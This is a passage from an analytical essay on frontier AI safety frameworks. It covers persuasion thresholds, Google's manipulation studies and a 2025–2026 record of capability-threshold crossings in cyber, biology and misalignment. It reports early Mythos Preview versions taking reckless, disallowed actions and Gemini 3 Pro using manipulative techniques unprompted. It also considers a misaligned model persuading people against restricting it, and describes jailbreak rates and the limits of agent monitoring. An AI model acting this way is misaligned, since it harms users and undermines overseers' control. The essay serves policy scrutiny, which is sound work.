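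But even a score of 99% would not have shown that a model had reached High, because OpenAI compared its models with strangers on a forum. A country-wide change agent is someone like a famous campaigner, whose influence depends on trust, reputation and years of repetition as well as good arguments. OpenAI had no published test that could measure how far a model was from High, so its conclusion that o3-mini fell short was plausible but rested on judgement.

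The removal therefore did not free any rated model from a restriction. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI dropped persuasion to rescue a particular product. The High threshold was also vague enough that the company could have kept rating models Medium for some time. But the removal meant that OpenAI no longer had to rate the persuasiveness of later models, including o3, a stronger reasoning model it released immediately after the revision.

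### Why OpenAI removed it

OpenAI's main reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its role in C2PA, a group that develops technical standards for recording where media came from, and to its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

Such records can help someone recognise a faked photograph, but they are much less useful against a persuasive chatbot, because its users usually know they are talking to an AI.

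The company now relies on its Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It still studies its models' persuasive abilities and their effects on users' emotional well-being. Parts of the old category remain elsewhere in the framework. Deception appears in the Research Category for undermining safeguards, and social engineering appears in the one for long-range autonomy.

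OpenAI also did not make persuasion a Research Category, which is harder to explain than its removal from the tracked list. A danger can become a Research Category without meeting OpenAI's five criteria, as nuclear weapons did. Leaving persuasion off both lists implied that OpenAI did not expect it to contribute to severe harm, or at least saw no need to prepare for such harm within the framework. Yet sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had described a model with Critical persuasion abilities as a weapon for controlling countries, and it did not explain why its view had changed.

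Several experts told Goldman and Kahn that the decision was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that helps people detect manipulated media, thought it unwise given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. She makes a good point about harm to individuals, but OpenAI's framework covers harm on a much larger scale.

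The anonymous researcher who defended the removal added that persuasion is more ambiguous than help with a bioweapon or a cyberattack. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for example, have found that conversations with chatbots can lead people to question conspiracy theories. The same ability can mislead people or correct their mistakes, so a developer cannot simply remove it through training.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

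Google DeepMind set its Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The changes must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model and must reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

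This definition avoids part of OpenAI's earlier problem by including severe harm in the threshold, so a model that was merely very good at selling products would not qualify. But this also makes the threshold harder to test, because the company has to judge both how persuasive a model is and whether that would lead to severe harm.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) labels the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Even so, if a model reached the level, the company would have to complete a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model externally. The framework recommends fairly modest protection against theft. Google reasons that very costly security is not justified because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

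OpenAI's criteria also give less weight to harms that develop slowly. Google treated that slowness as a reason for lighter security, while OpenAI's approach left persuasion with no threshold. However, Google did not give manipulation one of the lower Tracked Capability Levels that it introduced in April 2026 for CBRN weapons and for models' ability to evade oversight.

When Google announced the manipulation level, a representative said the company had built new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes these tests, for which the company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Some participants talked with a chatbot that Google had instructed to persuade them of a set position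 and had given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position.

Google measured people's opinions before and after, and also checked whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition. This makes the study more informative than one that asks only about opinions. On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did. Google found no significant difference between the two models, and neither came near the alert threshold, the point at which the critical level might be close.

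A separate test measured how often the models used manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than its predecessor, even when it hadn't been told to persuade anyone, but Google saw no sign that this made it more effective. Together, these results are a good argument for testing on people, because a developer that only counted manipulative phrases would have concluded that the newer model was more dangerous.

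However, the study was too small to detect modest effects. Google reports 421 people in the chatbot condition and 189 in the flashcard condition. If 30% of the flashcard group signed a petition, the chatbot would have to raise that to about 41% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many elections are decided by much smaller shifts. The lack of a significant difference between two models therefore does not show that they were equally persuasive, although the test is better suited to ruling out the very large effects that Google's threshold describes.

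Google DeepMind (2026) published another manipulation study in March and still called the level exploratory. Other developers have begun testing for harmful manipulation too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside CBRN weapons and cybersecurity. OpenAI lists it again in the framework it wrote for legal compliance, but doesn't describe any level of ability.

### From a changed opinion to a severe harm

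Persuasion experiments mostly measure what people say they think just after a conversation. For a change of opinion to cause severe harm, people have to keep the new opinion and act on it, in large enough numbers or in important enough positions. An experiment can show a large change in stated opinion and still provide little evidence about whether those later steps would follow.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) found that the methods that made chatbots more politically persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A campaign that only wanted to win people over could therefore spread false information without intending to.

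Some of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the chatbots persuaded people best in long conversations full of information. It is unclear how many people would choose such conversations outside a paid survey. The institute also expects that training a model further will improve persuasion more than making it larger. If so, a test of a model's standard version could miss what a campaign might achieve by training its own. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for testing such specially trained versions, but the 2025 revision dropped that requirement.

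A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether people take part:

votes changed = people reached × share who have a full conversation × share who change their preference × share who still hold it on election day

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a campaign reaches a million people, 5% of them have a full conversation, 4% of those change their preference, and a third of the changes last. The campaign would change about 670 votes. To overturn a margin of 10,000 votes, it would need 5,000 people to switch sides, since each switch narrows the margin by two votes. That would require reaching 7.5 million people, or 750,000 if half of those reached had a full conversation.

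A foreign agency must draw people into these conversations, but the company behind a popular chatbot already has millions under way. An employee who secretly changed the chatbot's instructions, or a misaligned model with aims of its own, would have the same access. OpenAI's investigations target customers who misuse its products, so they offer weaker protection against persuasion that starts inside the company.

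### What influence campaigns have achieved

OpenAI regularly bans accounts that it links to covert influence campaigns. When it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it noted that the campaigns it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. Its tests of single replies and short games did not measure either of these.

A campaign can also produce plenty of text but fail to find an audience. In August 2024, OpenAI banned accounts linked to an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments, some of them about the US presidential election. Most of the social media posts OpenAI found drew few or no likes, shares or comments.

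ChatGPT made the writing easier, but it could not provide an audience that trusted the source. An operator who borrows credibility from a source people already trust, such as an established news outlet, may gain more than one who only improves the prose. This fits OpenAI's view that persuasion depends on distribution as well as text quality.

Still, one failed campaign supports only a limited conclusion. Likes and shares measure attention, not whether people believed a post or changed their votes. OpenAI can also report only the campaigns it finds among its own users, and the most skilful operators may have avoided detection or used a model they ran themselves. Finally, the Iranian case shows what people did with 2024 models, whereas a threshold is meant to prepare for abilities that models do not have yet.

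### Severity

The case against treating persuasion as a severe danger is strongest for mass persuasion. No experiment or known campaign has come close to causing severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Fraud is the simplest way to cause harm measurable in dollars, but if each victim lost $2,000, a swindler would need 100 million victims to cause $200 billion in damage. The harm from a stolen election could be enormous, but it would depend on what the winner did and how courts, journalists and other politicians responded.

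That argument is weaker when the targets are few and powerful. A model that could talk a laboratory worker into sharing a dangerous sample, or an official into revealing passwords, would not have to persuade millions of people. OpenAI's old Critical level, which mentioned extracting secrets, covered this. Coggins and colleagues point out that a very persuasive model could also influence the leaders who decide whether it is safe to release.

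Persuasive abilities such as getting a trained official to act against their own interests would be a severe danger, but there is little evidence on how close models are to having them. Testing a chatbot on forum posts or petitions provides almost no evidence of whether it could persuade such an official.

### Measurability

Persuasion is hard to measure realistically, partly because researchers try not to do harm. OpenAI ran its voice study only in states where the Senate race was not close, and afterwards played participants clips that argued the other side. Google sought ethics committee approval and measured donations and petitions, which matter much less than a vote. It would be unethical to test a Critical model by letting it try to ruin people's lives.

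But ordinary persuasion is easier to measure than several other dangers in these frameworks. OpenAI set thresholds before its GPT-4o study and could then tell whether the model had crossed them. Google can run the same experiment on each new model. OpenAI made nuclear weapons a Research Category even though it has no comparable test for them.

If persuasive training tends to make models less accurate, as the findings of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, a developer could also run a cheaper test before release by checking the claims in a model's political arguments, without exposing anyone to them. This would not measure persuasion directly, and it could miss a model that persuades people with true but carefully selected facts. Still, a sharp fall in accuracy would be a reason to run a full study with human participants.

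### Irreversibility

OpenAI tracks only harms that people feel at once or cannot remedy, and most persuasion seems to cause neither kind. The persuasive effects of GPT-4o's voice had nearly disappeared after a week. Opponents can answer a false story, platforms can remove the accounts that spread it, and one chatbot can help correct beliefs that another encouraged. This is probably the best argument for handling today's persuasion through monitoring.

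However, a false story that people believe for three days does lasting damage if the election falls on the second day. More seriously, people who have been persuaded usually don't want the persuasion undone. In a biological attack, almost everyone agrees that something terrible has happened and wants it to stop, but a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people that nothing was wrong, or that those who wanted to restrict it were the real danger. The public response that OpenAI and Google both count on would then fail because of the harm it was supposed to correct.

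This possibility applies to models far more persuasive than any in the published tests. It is a reason to keep watching for the higher levels, which is the purpose of a Research Category, but not to hold back a model that writes as well as a good columnist. OpenAI had sound reasons not to attach heavy safeguards to the Medium level. It was already doing much of the monitoring work in February 2025, when it wrote that it needed better ways to assess real-world persuasion. It could resume by repeating the ChangeMyView test on its current models, which would at least show whether they have moved beyond the 80th to 90th percentile since the company stopped publishing ratings.

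## Which lines current models have crossed, and what followed

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly declared that a model had crossed a biology or cybersecurity threshold, or that they could not rule this out. Developers have made such declarations far less often about persuasion.

### The record since May 2025

| Date | Model | Threshold | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
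| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | CBRN weapons | Could not rule out | Release with ASL-3 protections |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Cyber | Reached the alert level, not the threshold | More frequent testing; release went ahead |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High, biology and chemistry | Treated as High, as a precaution | Release with safeguards against misuse |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High, cyber | Treated as High, as a precaution | Release with safeguards against misuse |
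| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Misalignment | Crossed, as several earlier models would have | A published risk assessment |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Critical, cyber | Could not rule out | A pause for work that fell short of new security rules |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Critical, cyber | Crossed | Release on 3 September, with limits on cyber tools |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | High, cyber and biology | Treated as High | Release with the safeguards from GPT-5.6 |

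Most of the 2025 entries are precautions. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer by itself. In June 2025, OpenAI had set out the safeguards it would add as its models approached the High threshold in biology. Google's entry is weaker because an alert only means that a model may soon reach the threshold.

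Both OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their rules shortly before these early crossings. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its ban on releasing models above Medium risk (Fortune, 2025), and three months later it released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old ban applied to the risk left after safeguards, and OpenAI might have rated ChatGPT agent as Medium once its filters were in place. But it would have had to argue that the filters lowered the risk from High to Medium, whereas the new rule requires only that they "sufficiently minimize" it.

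On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect a model from theft. The policy already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats the standard covers, and the revision extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. The revision left the threshold unchanged but made the standard easier to meet, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and first had to meet it.

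### How Astra reached Critical

Stein-Perlman thought, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded extremely high. Astra reached that threshold less than 17 months later.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in this domain if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (those the software's makers do not yet know about) "of all severity levels" in many critical systems that are hardened, meaning they have extra defences against attack. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

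The most direct evidence came from two long trials that OpenAI ran on widely used software. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it direct up to 64 subagents. Staff monitored the trials for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work.

In one trial, Astra took 29 hours to chain several previously unknown flaws in a web browser into a working attack. Experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The attack could run commands on the computer itself when the browser opened a malicious file.

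The other target was the kernel, the core of an operating system. Within 12 hours Astra had found several unknown flaws and built an attack that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, found a similar jump on a larger set of tasks involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. It successfully attacked browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let someone without a login read and change any data in a widely used database system. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

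Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into attacks. The result is less impressive because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it used two zero-days it discovered during the test.

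Such a model may also put OpenAI's internal research systems at risk. In a test based on the kinds of software those systems use, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke into one.

OpenAI could have justified a lower rating. Its own trials covered only two hardened products, fewer than the "many" in the threshold, and Irregular's results suggest that Astra still could not compromise the best-defended systems. OpenAI could also have read "all severity levels" strictly and kept Astra at High. It chose Critical instead, which is difficult to reconcile with the strong claim that developers choose thresholds to keep their models below all of them. But OpenAI had other reasons to choose the higher rating. A High rating would have looked complacent weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and a Critical rating advertises how capable the product is.

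### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but it described only the High standard in any detail.

OpenAI slowed development but did not stop it. It paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and on 7 August it paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls. OpenAI reported that some Astra training and testing met these requirements by 18 August. It also continued smaller training runs, partly to check its safeguards and gather evidence about how the models behaved.

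This response can be reconciled with the framework in two ways. First, the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* suitable safeguards, so the halt could end almost at once if the company wrote them down on the day it recognised the danger. Second, OpenAI did not formally rate Astra as Critical until 1 September, and by then it had written the new controls and moved much of its work under them. For a model that is only forecast to reach Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards, which OpenAI introduced in August.

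Both arguments depend on a generous reading. OpenAI described its new controls in some detail, but its August and September announcements did not set out a Critical standard for measuring them. The company chose the controls, put them in place and judged them sufficient, all within four weeks. As of early December, the revised framework that might define such a standard was still pending.

A complete halt might have been worse for safety in some respects, because it could have stopped OpenAI's safety and alignment work, which the company moved to the new secure systems first. But the framework could have exempted safety research and halted everything else. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the work that continued was safety research.

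The delay to Astra's release was also short. OpenAI released the model 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical, though the true delay could have been longer or shorter because the company never gave an earlier release date. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI had already said it would eventually release the model.

### The safeguards on Astra

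OpenAI planned for people using Astra to attack others and for Astra attacking something without anyone asking it to. OpenAI's worst cases included an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison favors Astra, because the prompts came from attackers that had learned to defeat earlier models. About one request in 12 still got past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers that check for harmful content and can block an answer. Four outside companies tested the whole system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious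 one. OpenAI's own searches found some jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and it added protections against them.

OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's strongest cyber abilities. A small group of testers received them first, and approved defenders could later get them through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked it to write a demonstration attack, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access. The programme allows these requests because defenders often need a demonstration to show that a flaw is real. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced requests, so approved users did not get everything the model could do.

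Under this arrangement, the danger depends heavily on vetting. An attacker who took over a defender's account would get much of the ability that OpenAI withholds from the public. OpenAI considered this possibility and requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to use stronger account security.

OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers use the model with tools, to catch attacks that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this monitoring as an additional layer behind the model's alignment. The monitoring runs while the agent acts, so a harmful action can happen before the system intervenes. For some requests from software developers, it can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

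Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards could block harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security. They could also delay businesses and agencies trying to fix their own systems.

### Mythos Preview and restraint without a threshold

Anthropic had faced a similar decision five months earlier. It reported in its 7 April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model could independently find and exploit zero-day flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. That description is close to OpenAI's definition of Critical. Anthropic decided against a public release and limited the model to partners who would use it to defend important software.

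Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the company to limit the model's release. The policy has no threshold for cyberattack, and the system card confirms that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". So a developer can hold back a model because of risks in a domain that its framework leaves out, even when a wider release would presumably bring in more money.

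Anthropic's delay was also longer than OpenAI's. Axios reports that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, about two months after it announced the preview. The comparison is rough because the two companies started with different safeguards and OpenAI had begun tightening its security before it rated Astra. But it does not support the idea that a written threshold produces a longer delay.

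A threshold could still have helped by covering internal use. Anthropic restricted the model's release but not its use by staff, who had worked with an early version since 24 February. The company did carry out a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before allowing widespread internal use. It later reported that early versions had, on rare occasions, taken reckless actions that were clearly not allowed. OpenAI's Critical threshold, by contrast, requires safeguards during development whether or not the company plans a release.

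Anthropic also set no conditions for reversing its decision. In April, outsiders could not tell which protections a public version would need, so in June they had no agreed standard for objecting. The company could have reversed the decision the next day without breaking its policy. A threshold could have set the conditions for reversal in advance, although OpenAI's threshold does not.

### A late report on Mythos Preview

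Anthropic's policy required it to publish an assessment of how its new model, Mythos, changed its view of the risks. Anthropic published the assessment on 7 April, 42 days after staff began using the model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was probably too late.

The better argument that the assessment was late is that many of the launch partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. The partners included Microsoft, Apple and Google, whose products reach much of the internet. Anthropic had to publish the assessment when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. If giving the partners access counted as public deployment, the assessment was weeks late. The policy did not define public deployment, but Anthropic seems to have treated the limited April release as one,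 and it is hard to see why the earlier, even more limited release was different.

A second argument relies on a 30-day deadline for models that Anthropic uses internally. The 30 days began only when the company determined that a model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. The policy set no date for deciding this, and Anthropic described the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The complaint's author thought it unclear whether the company had broken this rule, and doubted that such details mattered much for the largest risks, except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklists.

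Mythos Preview crossed Anthropic's misalignment threshold. That threshold mainly requires reporting, so few other requirements are in force when a report is late. In May, Anthropic revised its reporting rules for updates on individual models.

### The threshold for novel biological weapons

The same May revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, meaning weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The threshold had applied to models that could "significantly help" threats such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. In April Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, because they make almost anyone more productive. It judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, because it had meant a much larger change, like constant access to a world-leading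 expert. It added that it would probably revise the wording, and did so seven weeks later.

This looks like what critics describe, a developer rewriting a threshold as its models reach it. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to apply protections to a wider range of biological work, which would have hindered more legitimate researchers.

But Anthropic had evidence for its interpretation. It asked biology PhD graduates to use the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical flaws, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. Reviewers also found that the model was good at combining published knowledge but tended to over-complicate its designs and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. The revision also brought the policy's wording closer to that of an earlier version, which had described a similarly large step,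 from the skills of new PhD biologists to those of a world-class state weapons programme.

In one of Anthropic's tests, however, Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match leading experts at both modelling and designing biological sequences.

Anthropic was probably right about the model, but it set a poor precedent by applying its preferred reading of the threshold before changing the text. If a developer can do this whenever the literal wording is inconvenient, the wording does little to restrain it. Anthropic could have treated the threshold as crossed until the revision took effect, or fixed the text before assessing the model.

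The dispute continued with Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model that Anthropic also placed below this threshold. Outside reviewers agreed with the conclusion based on the public evidence, but worried about how much of that evidence came from a handful of people. Anthropic may have used fewer than ten experts, including only three on chemical weapons. In one automated test, human participants had two to three hours to design biological sequences, while the model had a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Before release, Anthropic let outsiders examine a version of the model for other risks, but it disclosed no such check for biological and chemical weapons.

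OpenAI has a similar threshold, Critical in biology, and found that Astra fell short of it on all four tests OpenAI now uses. The table gives Astra's best score on each.

| What the model had to predict | Astra | Score that would suggest Critical |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
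| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra came closest on virus shells, where it scored almost the same as Sol. These tests measure skills related to designing a dangerous agent, but none involves designing one. OpenAI calls the required scores preliminary. For three of the tests, it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts, which shows how much the scores depend on judgement.

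Three of the four tests are new. OpenAI retired two older tests when it introduced them, but still published Astra's scores on both. Astra scored 0% on one, where 30% would have suggested Critical, and 11% on the other, where 90% would have. One of the old tests was also flawed, because a variable name revealed to some early versions of the model that each question had only one correct answer. Publishing both sets of results lets readers check whether changing the tests altered the conclusion, and other developers could do the same when they revise a threshold.

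### What the crossings have in common

The declared crossings are in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and misalignment. They refute the strong claim about OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as a whole, but it could still hold for automated AI research, where neither company has declared a crossing. The Hugging Face breach is not recorded as a crossing because it falls in a domain without a threshold.

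No declared crossing is known to have permanently stopped a release. Every model in the record above reached users outside the company, although Mythos Preview went only to selected partners. This evidence is biased because developers usually announce a rating when they release a model, so outsiders might never hear of a model that a company abandoned after a bad test result.

The weaker claim, that thresholds bind only where the required safeguards are not too burdensome for the developer, fits the evidence better but needs correcting. It fits the High ratings in biology and cybersecurity well, because OpenAI already had the safeguards. But it also implies that a developer would delay or dispute a crossing that called for a halt. Instead, within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced it, and later confirmed the rating on evidence it could have contested.

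OpenAI did not accept a long halt. Its framework did not specify the Critical standard, so the company could decide what would let development continue. Astra's 27 days and the two months before Anthropic released a safer Mythos were both far short of the six-month delay that would count clearly against the weaker claim.

Cybersecurity may also have been the easiest domain for keeping a halt short. OpenAI already knew how to isolate computers, restrict accounts and monitor activity, although doing so for Astra was expensive. A Critical rating in self-improvement would be harder to handle, because nobody yet knows which safeguards would be enough for a model that can do AI research better than people.
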